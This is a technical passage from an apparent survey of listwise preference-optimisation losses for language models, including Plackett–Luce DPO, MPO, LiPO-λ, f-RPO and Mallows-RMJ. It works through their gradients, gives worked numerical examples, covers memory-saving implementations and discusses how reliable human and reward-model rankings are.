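The difference is clearest at the start of training, when all scores are equal. The all-pairs sum then has symmetrical derivatives of −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5, from the best response to the worst. The Plackett–Luce derivatives are −0.75, −0.42, +0.08 and +1.08, so the loss lowers the worst response's score more strongly than it raises the best one's. With nine responses, the derivatives for the best and worst are −0.89 and +1.83. The judge never picks the worst response, so every stage lowers its score, while only stage 1 affects the best response's score. A model in which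 the judge picks the worst response first, then the next worst, and so on, would reverse this pattern. For three or more responses, it would also assign different probabilities to the same rankings.

### Why the derivatives sum to zero

The derivatives in each row of the table sum to zero, apart from rounding, because every stage of the Plackett–Luce loss contributes zero in total. At each stage, the judge's choice contributes −1, and all the responses still in the list contribute their choice probabilities, which sum to 1.

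We can also show that the four derivatives sum to zero without calculating them. Adding the same number to all four scores leaves the loss unchanged, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The sum of the derivatives is the rate at which the loss changes under such a shift, so it must be zero. The same argument holds for any loss that depends only on differences between scores, including DPO.

A policy trained on rankings, like one trained on pairs, can therefore learn how far apart the scores should be but not their absolute values. Scores of 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4 give a loss of 2.36, and so do scores of −0.6, −0.1, −0.9 and −1.4, which are each lower by 1. With β = 0.1, lowering a response's implicit reward by 1 divides its probability by e¹⁰, about 22,000. All four responses, including the best, could become 22,000 times less probable without changing the loss, and the lost probability would go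 to responses outside the list.

The average score can still change during training, even though the derivatives sum to zero. Each update multiplies each derivative by β and by the gradient of that response's log-probability. These gradients overlap because all the responses depend on the same parameters, so raising A's score can raise or lower B's. Yamashita and colleagues point out that a response's probability can change even when its derivative is zero.

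A common shift can seriously damage a model's output. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) trained 17 base models with a Plackett–Luce loss on lists of four responses about driving decisions. Each response was scored by its average log-probability per token, with no reference policy. In 14 of the models the output collapsed by the study's criterion, usually because most of the probability that training took from other tokens went to a single token. One Llama-2 model ranked the right response first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but almost every text it generated degenerated into repeating one meaningless fragment. Ordinary DPO at its usual settings did not cause this kind of collapse, though it did produce a milder shift of the same kind.

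### Stopping early: the single best and the top k

Judges often provide less than a full ranking, and the Plackett–Luce loss is easy to shorten. If the judge names only the best response, y_w, one keeps stage 1 and drops the rest:

L_best = −E[log( exp s(x,y_w) / Σ exp s(x,y_i) )], where the sum runs over the whole list.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) introduced this softmax loss as S-DPO in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. Their language model reads a list of films, books or songs that a user has chosen and predicts the next one. The data show which item the user chose next but not how the user would have ordered the others, so Chen and colleagues compare the chosen item with several others drawn at random. To derive the loss, they add up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of every ordering that starts with the chosen item. Once that item is in first place,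 the probabilities of all orderings of the rest sum to 1, so only the first softmax remains. With one rejected item, the loss reduces to the DPO loss.

Among rejected items, the gradient of S-DPO is largest for those with high scores, which Chen and colleagues call hard negatives. If the judge in the worked example had named only A as the best, the derivatives would be −0.74 for A, +0.43 for B, +0.19 for C and +0.12 for D, so B would receive 58% of the downward push. This is useful if B is a wrong answer with a high score, but if B is the second-best response, the loss pushes it down far more than the full ranking would.

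S-DPO also takes less computation than separate DPO pairs. With one chosen item and three rejected ones, S-DPO processes four responses, while three DPO pairs require processing six because each pair repeats the chosen item. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same loss to multimodal models.

Tang and Feng arrive at this formula from economics, where the softmax model of choice is called the multinomial logit. In their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), the prompt is the context of a choice and the responses are the products. The number of responses can vary by prompt, so a developer can collect more where finer distinctions seem worthwhile. They also apply the framework to Mallows models, which use positions in a ranking instead of scores.

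If the judge picks and orders only the best k responses, the loss keeps only the first k stages. The denominators still include every response the judge has not yet picked, so the unranked ones still count as competitors. Setting k = 1 gives the single-best loss, and k = K−1 gives the full ranking. In the example, knowing that A is first and B second changes the derivatives for A, B, C and D to −0.74, +0.01, +0.45 and +0.28. The loss no longer pushes B down much. It pushes C down harder than D because C has the higher score, though nothing in the data indicates that C is better.

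| What the judge provides | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response only | −0.74 | +0.43 | +0.19 | +0.12 |
| Top two in order | −0.74 | +0.01 | +0.45 | +0.28 |
| Full ranking | −0.74 | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.65 |

Plackett–Luce is harder to apply when several responses are good but not ranked against each other. The probability that all the good responses come before all the bad ones is a sum over every order of the good ones, which has 24 terms for four good responses and 40,320 for eight. *Mult-DPO* (2026) derives this sum but rejects it as a training loss, calling it infeasible even for moderate numbers of good responses. Yamashita and colleagues avoid listing the orders by working through subsets of the responses, which is practical for small groups.

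### From an appendix to a standard baseline

Rafailov and colleagues left the Plackett–Luce loss in their appendix and ran their experiments on pairs.

Song, Yu and colleagues derived a nearly identical formula, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), from the Bradley–Terry loss in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (AAAI 2024). They first added more rejected responses to the denominator, which contrasts the best response with all the others but ignores the order among the others. To include that order, they then dropped the best response, contrasted the next one with those below it, and repeated this until the list ran out. They remarked only afterwards that the result resembled the Plackett–Luce model.

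Unlike the DPO version, PRO scores each response by its average log-probability per token under the policy, with no reference policy, so its ranking loss does not correspond to the objective of reward minus a KL penalty. To keep the text fluent, Song and colleagues add an NLL term, which trains the model to imitate the top response. Its weight is 0.05(K−1)², which rises from 0.05 for a pair to 0.8 for five responses. Without the NLL term, PRO on pairs is the same as SimPO, a later variant of DPO that also has no reference policy, except that SimPO requires the preferred response to win by a set margin.

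A ranking leaves out the size of the gaps between responses, so Song and colleagues also tried an extended version of PRO that estimates them with a reward model. It rescales the scores so that larger gaps in quality produce stronger contrasts. This helped significantly when they trained without the NLL term and helped less with it.

Researchers now mostly treat the loss as a starting point or a baseline. *LiPO* (2024) uses it as one of several ranking losses. *Follow the Winners* (2026) derives the Plackett–Luce likelihood, together with a KL penalty, from a general theory of control instead of assuming a ranking loss. Wu and colleagues modify PL-DPO to tolerate errors in the rankings.

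The loss is also used when responses are constructed in a known order. In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) start with an accurate video caption and have a language model add errors one at a time. Each caption keeps all the errors of the one before it, so no human has to rank them. The captions also share the same structure, which prevents differences in phrasing or length from revealing the order. They train on the whole chain with the Plackett–Luce form of DPO and compare it with ordinary DPO on the top two captions. To prevent the model's output from collapsing, they add a next-token prediction loss with a weight of 0.1.

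## Other losses over groups: set contrasts and rank weights

Sorting responses into good and bad is easier than ranking them, and for a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, it is often all a judge can do. The Plackett–Luce loss is a poor fit for such data because it has to sum over every order of the good responses. Several simpler losses contrast the good set with the bad set directly.

### Sets of good and bad responses

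Leng and colleagues write four of these losses in one notation. Suppose a prompt has m good responses with scores s_i and n bad responses with scores s_j, where a score is the implicit reward, as before. Let W be the sum of exp s_i over the good responses, and V the sum of exp s_j over the bad ones.

| Loss | Formula for one prompt | Coefficient of good response i | Coefficient of bad response j |
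|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(mean s_i − mean s_j) | −σ(mean s_j − mean s_i)/m | σ(mean s_j − mean s_i)/n |
| All-pairs | −log σ(s_i − s_j), averaged over all mn pairs | −σ(s_j − s_i)/m, averaged over the bad responses | σ(s_j − s_i)/n, averaged over the good responses |
| Softmax | −log[exp s_i/(exp s_i + V)], averaged over the good responses | −[V/(exp s_i + V)]/m | exp s_j/(exp s_i + V), averaged over the good responses |
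| MPO | −log[W/(W + V)] | −[V/(W + V)] · exp s_i/W | exp s_j/(W + V) |

Each coefficient is the derivative of the loss with respect to a response's score, so a negative coefficient again means that training pushes that score up. With one good and one bad response, all four losses are the same as DPO. With one good response and several bad ones, softmax and MPO reduce to the single-best loss.

The losses give different results when the scores within a set differ. Suppose A and B are good, with scores of −1 and 2, and C and D are bad, with scores of 1 and −1. The policy already ranks B highest, but it ranks the good response A below the bad response C.

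| Loss | A (good, −1) | B (good, 2) | C (bad, 1) | D (bad, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.19 | −0.19 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| All-pairs | −0.35 | −0.08 | +0.29 | +0.14 |
| Softmax | −0.45 | −0.15 | +0.52 | +0.07 |
| MPO | −0.01 | −0.27 | +0.25 | +0.03 |

The margin loss depends only on the gap between the two averages, so it pushes A and B up equally, even though only A's score is too low. A very high score for B could also offset a very low one for A.

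The all-pairs loss rewards every good response for beating every bad one. It mostly pushes up A, which loses to C and ties with D, and pushes B up only a little, since B already beats both.

The softmax loss compares each good response with all the bad ones at once. A bad response with a high score makes up most of V, so the loss pushes C down seven times as hard as D.

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, derived the MPO loss differently, as the negative logarithm of the probability that a response drawn from the whole group by softmax is good. One good response with a high score is enough to make this loss small. MPO therefore pushes B's score up about 20 times as strongly as A's. The loss would hardly change if A's score fell further, so the policy can learn one good way of answering without learning the others. This loses variety, though that may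 be harmless when the good responses are interchangeable, such as several correct solutions to one problem.

These differences develop only during training. At the start every score is zero, and if the two sets are equally large, the margin, all-pairs and MPO losses have the same gradient. With eight good and eight bad responses, each coefficient in that gradient has magnitude 1/16, and the softmax loss has the same gradient multiplied by 16/9.

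When the sets are unequal, as they often are in online training, the losses also weight prompts differently. For a prompt with seven correct answers and one wrong one, again with all scores equal, the coefficients of the correct answers add up to −1/8 under MPO and −1/2 under the other three losses. With one correct answer and seven wrong ones, the total is −7/8 under MPO and softmax, and still −1/2 under margin and all-pairs. So MPO puts most weight on the prompts that the policy usually gets wrong.

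The choice among the four seems to matter little in practice, since Leng and colleagues found that all four produced models of similar quality. In their experiments, they divide each response's log-ratio by its length so that long responses do not get larger scores merely for containing more tokens. This is why they use β between 2 and 15, whereas 0.1 is common for DPO.

### Weighting by distance from the mean

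MPO treats a barely acceptable response like an excellent one. If numerical ratings are available, the policy's scores can be trained to match them instead of separating the responses into two sets. InfoNCA, which Gupta and colleagues use as a baseline, turns the ratings into target probabilities with a softmax and trains the policy's softmax over the group towards them. The coefficient of each response is its current probability minus its target. InfoNCA therefore pushes down a good response whose probability already exceeds its target, which MPO never does. InfoNCA also depends on the exact size of the ratings, which reward models often get wrong.

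Gupta and colleagues' weighted version, W-MPO, keeps the two sets, with responses rated above the prompt's mean in the good set and the rest in the bad set. Before taking exponentials, W-MPO adds α|S − mean| to each score, where S is the rating and α is a constant. Responses far from the mean then make up a larger share of the sums W and V, and so receive more of the gradient. The idea is that a judge's ratings are more reliable and informative for these responses than for those near the mean.

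The paper's appendix gives a different formula, which adds the signed term α(S − mean), and this changes the result considerably. The table shows the coefficients at the start of training for four responses rated 9, 7, 5 and 3, with α = 0.5.

| Added to the score | Rated 9 | Rated 7 | Rated 5 | Rated 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (MPO) | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| α × distance from the mean | −0.37 | −0.13 | +0.13 | +0.37 |
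| α × signed difference from the mean | −0.09 | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.03 |

The absolute distance pushes hardest on the best and worst responses, as intended. The signed difference pushes less on the worst response than on the one rated 5, because the negative term shrinks the worst response's exponential. This contradicts the appendix, which describes the signed version as pushing harder against responses further below the mean. The signed difference also weakens the whole gradient, because it enlarges the good responses' exponentials whether or not the policy favors those responses.

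Gupta and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using more responses. They define "alignment bias" as the difference between the average of some measurable attribute, such as length, in the trained model's output and its average over all acceptable responses. They prove that this bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n when the model trains on n good responses per prompt. The proof assumes that the attribute has bounded variance, that the good responses are independent draws from the acceptable ones, and that the model can represent the true distribution.

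The proof then equates the trained model's average with the average of the n good responses it saw. The 1/√n is the standard error of a sample mean. This step uses neither the MPO loss nor the rejected responses, and it is doubtful for MPO, which can put nearly all the probability on one good response. It would better suit a model that simply imitates its examples. Independent sampling is also a strong assumption when a reward model has picked the top two of five responses, as in the paper's experiments with newly generated data.

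The argument also isn't a reason to prefer many responses per prompt over many prompts. Errors on different prompts are independent, so they largely cancel in the overall average. By the same reasoning, 10,000 prompts with one good response each reduce the expected bias to 1% of the attribute's standard deviation.

### Training on a ranking metric

A full ranking lets a loss treat some mistakes as worse than others. Search engines have long needed this, because people read results from the top and rarely reach the bottom. A standard measure of search quality, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), takes three steps to compute:

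1. Convert each item's quality label into a gain, usually 2^label − 1.
2. Multiply the gain by a discount that depends on where the model ranked the item, usually 1/log₂(1 + rank), and add up the results.
3. Divide by the largest total that any order could achieve, so that a perfect ranking gets 1.

*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) illustrates the calculation with four responses labelled 5, 4, 3 and 2, which the policy scores 9, 1, 5 and 2. The policy wrongly ranks the second-best response last.

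| Response | Label | Gain | Policy's score | Policy's rank | Discount | Gain × discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 31 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 | 31.0 |
| B | 4 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 0.43 | 6.5 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.63 | 4.4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

The total is 43.4. The correct order would give 45.3, so NDCG is 0.96. Misplacing B lowers the score only slightly because A is still on top. Fully reversing the correct order still gives 0.62.

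*LiPO* uses this metric to weight pairs. Its best-known loss, LiPO-λ, is the DPO loss summed over all pairs in a ranking, with each pair multiplied by a "Lambda weight":

L_λ = −E[Σ Δ_ij log σ(s_i − s_j)], summed over pairs in which i has the higher label,

Δ_ij = |gain_i − gain_j| × |discount_i − discount_j|.

The weight is the amount by which the discounted total would change if responses i and j swapped places in the policy's current order. Swapping A and D in the example would move a gain of 31 from first place to third and a gain of 3 from third to first, so the total would change by 28 × 0.5 = 14. The table shows each Lambda weight multiplied by the usual DPO weight, σ(s_j − s_i).

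| Pair | Lambda weight | DPO weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 9.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A–C | 8.9 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| A–D | 14.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| B–C | 1.6 | 0.98 | 1.57 |
| B–D | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| C–D | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The pairs with A have the largest Lambda weights, but they contribute almost nothing to the gradient because the policy already orders them correctly by a wide margin. Nearly all of the gradient comes from the two misordered pairs, B–C and B–D. B–C contributes more because C is in a higher position than D.

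The formula is a sum over pairs, but each pair's weight depends on the whole list through the ranks. These ranks come from the policy and change during training, whereas the Plackett–Luce loss uses the judge's fixed order. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are tied at zero, so the first weights depend on how the software breaks ties. With two responses, the ranks are always 1 and 2, so LiPO-λ becomes the DPO loss weighted by the difference in gain.

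LiPO-λ also departs from Plackett–Luce by using the labels. *LiPO* gives the example of two lists in the same order, labelled (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). LiPO-λ weights the comparison of best with worst about 50 times as heavily in the first list as in the second. The labels come from a model that compares two responses at a time. A response's label is its average probability of winning against the responses in its list, so it lies between 0 and 1. In that range, 2^label − 1 differs from the label by at most 0.09. The emphasis on A is therefore much weaker in actual training than in the example above, where labels go up to 5.

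LiPO-λ improves NDCG only indirectly, by reweighting another loss. NDCG is hard to train on directly because it depends only on the order of the scores. A small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and when two scores cross, the metric jumps. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, instead train on a smooth approximation of NDCG. They call the method Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA); in the 2024 version, they called it Ordinal Preference Optimization (OPO).

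Sorting assigns one response to each position. PPA instead lets every response occupy every position to some degree. The share of response j in position k, out of K, is a softmax over the responses with exponents

[(K + 1 − 2k) s_j − Σ_l |s_j − s_l|] / T,

where T is a temperature. For the first position, the factor K + 1 − 2k is K − 1, which favours high scores. For the last position it is −(K − 1), which favours low ones. The sum of distances is smallest for responses in the middle of the list, so it favours those, and it decides the middle positions.

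With the scores 9, 1, 5 and 2 and T = 1, the first position is 98% A and 2% C, and the last is 73% B and 27% D. At T = 10, A's share of the first position falls to 47%. As T approaches zero, each share approaches 0 or 1 and the method becomes ordinary sorting.

The rest of the calculation follows NDCG. Each position's gain is the average of the responses' gains, weighted by their shares in that position. PPA multiplies each position's gain by its discount, adds up the results, divides by the best possible total, and uses the negative of that ratio as the loss. The shares in each position add up to 1, but one response's shares across all positions may not, so it could count more than once. PPA therefore adjusts the shares with Sinkhorn scaling before calculating the gains. When Zhao and colleagues removed this step from a 0.5-billion-parameter model's training, the model's win rate against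 the starting model fell from 64% to 57%.

Zhao and colleagues got their best results at T = 1 and worse ones at lower temperatures, where the loss approximates NDCG more closely. They suggest that a sharper approximation brings back flat regions where the gradient vanishes and forces an order on responses of nearly equal quality. The approximation at T = 1 is also looser in practice than in the example, because implicit rewards are usually much closer together than 9 and 1. With rewards of 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4, the top response would get only 53% of the weight for first position, so the loss would approximate NDCG only roughly.

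ApproxNDCG, which Zhao and colleagues tested as a baseline, smooths the ranks in NDCG and leaves the gains unchanged. It sets a response's rank to 1 plus a sum of sigmoids, one for each competing response, each close to 1 if that competitor has a much higher score. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) describes DRPO, which also trains on a differentiable form of NDCG.

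The case for all of these losses relies on an analogy with search. A language model usually gives one answer instead of displaying the whole list as a search engine does. This is a reason to care most about the top of the ranking, but not a reason to use a logarithmic discount in particular.

### Comparing high ranks with low ranks

Haldar and colleagues' f-RPO weights ranks differently. It uses each ranking to define two distributions over responses, one favouring high ranks and the other low ranks, and trains the implicit reward to separate them as well as possible.

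To sample from the two distributions, one first draws a rank i, with probability ρ(i) proportional to k − i in a list of k responses. The response at rank i is a sample from the high-rank distribution. Next, one draws a lower rank j, with probability q(j|i) proportional to j − i, and the response there is a sample from the low-rank distribution. The weights therefore favour responses that beat many others and comparisons between distant ranks. The loss is

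L_f-RPO = −E[Σ ρ(i) ( g(s_i) − Σ q(j|i) f*(g(s_j)) )],

where i runs from 1 to k − 1 and j runs from i + 1 to k. The function f determines how to measure the distance between the two distributions, and f* is its convex conjugate, a standard transform of f. The function g is increasing and keeps the scores within the range that f* accepts. When the loss is at its minimum, minus the loss equals the distance between the distributions, called an f-divergence. KL divergence is one example.

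Haldar and colleagues got their best results from two choices of f:

- **Reverse KL:** E[Σ ρ(i) ( exp(−s_i) + Σ q(j|i) s_j )]
- **Total variation:** ½ E[Σ ρ(i) ( −σ(s_i) + Σ q(j|i) σ(s_j) )]

Both losses are sums of terms that each contain a single score, not a difference between scores. Collecting the terms by rank shows how the weights work. For four responses, these are the two distributions and the coefficients of the reverse-KL loss.

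| Rank | Share of high-rank distribution | Share of low-rank distribution | Coefficient if all scores are 0 | Coefficient if all scores are −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | −0.50 | −1.36 |
| 2 | 33% | 8% | −0.25 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 17% | 28% | +0.11 | −0.18 |
| 4 | 0% | 64% | +0.64 | +0.64 |

Under DPO, Plackett–Luce and the other losses above, the coefficients add up to zero, so lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the loss. Under the reverse-KL loss, when all four scores have fallen to −1, the coefficients add up to −1.72, and training pushes the scores of the top three responses back up. But the bottom response's term in the loss is linear in its score, so the downward push on it stays at 0.64 however low its score is.

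With total variation, by contrast, rank alone determines the direction of each push, up for the top two responses and down for the bottom two. The push weakens as a score moves away from zero in either direction, so no response gets pushed hard indefinitely. If all four scores fall together, however, the pushes still cancel and don't bring the scores back up.

With k = 2, ρ and q both equal 1, and the loss becomes −g(s_w) + f*(g(s_l)) for a preferred response w and a rejected response l. It belongs to a family of losses that score each response separately, unlike DPO, which puts the difference s_w − s_l inside one sigmoid. Haldar and colleagues place KTO and BCO in this family. KTO learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, and BCO trains the implicit reward as a classifier of good and bad responses.

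Their main theorem is that, at the optimum, the implicit rewards follow the true order of the responses. β must be small enough for the policy's probabilities to follow it too. The theorem assumes that all the responses to a prompt are independent draws from one distribution. The training data in their experiments don't meet this assumption, because each list has one response from each of five differently configured generators. The weakest generator's response came last about 80% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the policy can give every response its ideal score. But a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so its implicit rewards cannot take arbitrary values. DPO avoids this difficulty because its loss depends only on differences between scores.

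### Fitting a group into memory

Training on a response takes two passes through the model. The forward pass computes the response's log-probability and stores every layer's intermediate results, called activations. The backward pass uses the activations to compute the gradient. For long responses, the activations can take up a large part of a processor's memory.

Training by imitation can process one response at a time and discard its activations before moving on to the next. In a coupled loss such as MPO, the coefficient of A depends on the scores of B, C and D, so the backward pass for A cannot begin until the model has processed the whole group. The straightforward implementation keeps every response's activations until then, so a group of 16 needs about eight times the activation memory of a DPO pair.

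Leng and colleagues avoid this by computing the coefficients beforehand:

1. Run the policy on every response in the group without storing activations, and record the log-probabilities.
2. Subtract the reference policy's log-probabilities and multiply by β to get the scores.
3. Compute each coefficient c_i, the derivative of the group loss with respect to score s_i, and from then on treat it as a fixed number.
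4. For each response, run an ordinary forward and backward pass on c_i s_i, add the result to the running gradient, and discard the activations.
5. Update the parameters once, after the last response.

Steps 3 and 4 replace the group loss with a surrogate, Σ c_i s_i, which has no coupling between responses. The gradient is nevertheless exact, by the chain rule. The group loss L depends on the parameters only through the scores, so its gradient is

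∇L = Σ (∂L/∂s_i) ∇s_i = Σ c_i ∇s_i,

and this is also the gradient of the surrogate. The equality holds only at the parameters for which step 1 computed the coefficients, so the parameters must not change until step 5. The two forward passes must also agree, which rules out random elements such as dropout unless both passes use the same random choices.

In the example with A, B, C and D, the MPO coefficients are −0.01, −0.27, +0.25 and +0.03. The surrogate has a value of −0.31, while the true loss is 0.33. The surrogate's gradient is correct, but its value does not measure progress. Its second derivatives are also wrong, because it ignores how the coefficients change with the scores. These errors do not affect common optimisers such as AdamW, which use only first derivatives.

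Processing each pair separately also saves memory with the all-pairs loss, because that loss is an average over pairs. This would not work for the margin, softmax or MPO loss. It is also slow, since every response appears in several pairs. Leng and colleagues compared the three versions, which need the following resources for eight good and eight bad responses.

| Version | Forward and backward passes | Extra forward passes | Activation memory | Growth of model computation with group size |
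|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 16 | 0 | Grows with the group | Linear |
| Pair by pair | 128 | 0 | Two responses at a time | Quadratic |
| Surrogate | 16 | 16 | Does not grow with the group | Linear |

The joint and surrogate versions also compare all 64 pairs of scores, but this takes almost no time because it is simple arithmetic on numbers the model has already produced. The surrogate takes longer mainly because it needs an extra forward pass. A backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass should add roughly a third to the time. The increase is closer to a quarter with gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by repeating part of the forward computation.

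Leng and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained models of 4 and 7 billion parameters on one H100 processor with 80 GB of memory, with checkpointing on. The joint version often ran out of memory with large groups or long responses. The surrogate's memory use stayed nearly constant as groups grew, and training with it took only modestly longer.

Both versions still need more computation when each prompt has more responses. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 older V100 processors. Training took about three and a half hours with one pair per prompt, and between 11 hours 39 minutes and 12 hours 56 minutes with eight responses per prompt, with little difference between pairwise and listwise losses. Leng and colleagues had to halve their groups from 16 responses to eight when they moved to a 32-billion-parameter model.

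## Noisy, partial and tied rankings

The Plackett–Luce likelihood has a factor for every place in a ranking except the last, and it assumes equal noise in every choice. Real judges' choices are probably noisier for some places than for others. Judges can often pick the best of eight answers easily, but may be close to guessing when they decide which of two mediocre answers belongs in fifth place.

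Noise in the lower places also distorts the reward estimates that the top choices would give on their own. Suppose exp r is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Judges pick the best response with exactly the probabilities the Plackett–Luce model gives, then toss a coin for second place. A loss that uses only the first choices recovers the true gap in r between A and C, log 4 ≈ 1.4. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the full rankings gives a gap of about 0.8, and more data will not correct this error.

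Economists see the same shrinkage in consumer surveys, where estimated preferences tend to weaken as the model includes more of the lower ranks. Many attribute this to people carelessly ranking the options they dislike, but it can also come from assuming the wrong noise distribution. Nair, Bhat and colleagues find in *On the Use of Probit-Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis* that a model with normally distributed noise makes better use of rankings than Plackett–Luce, which economists call the rank-ordered logit.

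### How consistently people rank

People often disagree even about which of two responses is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers who compared pairs of summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human-written one, but about 65% of the time when both summaries were random samples from the same policy, as responses in a listwise training group often are. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

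Ranking a longer list does not obviously make people less consistent. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT labellers ranked whole lists of responses and agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A separate group, whose judgments were not used for training, agreed 77% of the time. But the tasks and labellers differed from those in the summarisation study, so the similar figures don't isolate the effect of list length.

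*Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024) gives a less encouraging result. Three annotators each ranked three explanations in 104 tasks. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.42 for two of the annotators, or the same order for about 71% of pairs, but 0.167 for all three, or about 58%. Guessing would give 50%. The study attributes the low agreement to personal taste in explanations. It had no group of annotators judge pairs for comparison.

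Evidence on annotation time is also indirect. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query. They presumably spent much of that time reading. Ranking four responses requires reading four texts, while judging the six possible pairs separately requires reading twelve, so a ranking should take less time per comparison.

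Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, compared two ways of ranking medical images by quality. Raters either compared pairs without any sorting or compared pairs chosen by a sorting algorithm, which skipped comparisons whose results followed from earlier answers. Sorting produced a full ranking from far fewer comparisons, and agreement between raters was no lower. The result may not carry over to long texts, because judging them is a different task from judging image quality.

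Annotators can also save effort by skipping the hardest part of the ranking, the order of the middle items. In best–worst scaling, they see four items and name only the best and the worst, which settles five of the six pairwise comparisons. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) used this method to collect judgments about sentences.

### Reward models in place of people

Most of the recent experiments with listwise losses use no human rankings. Tang and Feng sampled five responses per prompt and ranked them with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Haldar and colleagues used the same reward model and kept only the rankings in which neighbouring scores were well separated. Wu and colleagues used UltraFeedback's AI ratings in their offline experiments and a reward model in their online ones.

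A reward model gives every response a score, so it can rank eight responses as easily as two. Fatigue doesn't affect its rankings as it can affect people's, but its errors are different. A reward model that overrates long answers will overrate them in every list, so collecting more rankings from it won't average the error out.

These experiments therefore test how well a policy learns a reward model's order, not whether the fourth place in a human ranking is worth paying for. In Tang and Feng's experiments, longer rankings did not always help, and near-ties in the reward model's scores could explain why. Tang and Feng offer the burden of ranking too many responses as a possible explanation, but annotator fatigue cannot have caused the result because a reward model did all the ranking. Haldar and colleagues, who had removed near-ties, found that longer rankings did help.

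AI judgments can still be a reasonable substitute for human ones when the choice is clear. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports that human annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. When all three annotators agreed, AI judges (prompted language models, not reward models) matched them 76% to 98% of the time, depending on the judging method and the type of comparison. These unanimous cases are likely to be the easy ones.

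### Mallows-RMJ: using only the order

Tang and Feng's alternative to Plackett–Luce is a Mallows model, which uses a central ranking instead of scores. Rankings further from the central one are less likely, with a ranking at distance d having probability proportional to φ^d, where φ lies between 0 and 1. Judges almost always report the central ranking when φ is close to 0 and rank almost at random when it is close to 1.

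Mallows models are usually hard to use because finding the probability of a single choice requires a sum over all rankings. Tang and Feng avoid the sum by measuring distance with the Reverse Major Index (RMJ). It goes down the judge's list of K responses and adds K − i whenever the responses in places i and i + 1 are in the opposite order to the central ranking. In a list of four, a reversal at the top adds 3 and one at the bottom adds 1. The probability of choosing y from a set S as the best is then

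P(y | S) = φ^d(y,S) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(|S|−1)),

where d(y,S) is the number of responses in S that the central ranking places above y. With four responses and φ = 0.5, the probabilities are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%, whether the responses are nearly equal or far apart in quality.

With two responses, the judge picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + φ) and errs with probability φ/(1 + φ). If two labellers make independent errors at the same rate, 73% agreement implies an error rate of 16%, or φ ≈ 0.19. φ can vary between prompts but not between pairs of responses to the same prompt. This restriction makes the model less realistic than Bradley–Terry, since people agree more when one response is clearly better.

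To turn the model into a loss, Tang and Feng use the policy's implicit rewards to define the central ranking. For a pair, the negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant, −log φ if the policy scores the rejected response higher, and zero otherwise. This step function has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a sigmoid:

L_pair = −log φ(x) · σ(s_l − s_w).

For a single best response, they sum this term over all the rejected ones. If the judge orders the top k of the responses in S, the loss is

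L_k = −log φ(x) · [Σ (|S| − i) σ(s_{i+1} − s_i) + Σ σ(s_j − s_k)],

where i runs from 1 to k − 1 and j runs over the unranked responses.

With smoothing, the loss again depends on the sizes of the score gaps as well as on order, but it caps the penalty for any one pair. The table compares the weight each loss gives to a pair, taking −log φ = 1.

| s_w − s_l | DPO weight | Mallows-RMJ weight |
|---|---|---|
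| −3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the policy strongly contradicts a label, DPO makes its largest updates and Mallows-RMJ makes almost none. Mallows-RMJ's small updates help if the label is wrong, but they correct the policy very slowly if the label is right.

Mallows-RMJ also puts less weight than Plackett–Luce on the bottom of a ranking. In the earlier example, where A, B, C and D have scores of 0.4, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4, both losses lower D's score, but the derivative is 0.65 under Plackett–Luce and 0.24 under Mallows-RMJ. The derivative that raises A's score is nearly the same under both, at about 0.7 in magnitude. This weighting is sensible if the lower places are the least reliable.

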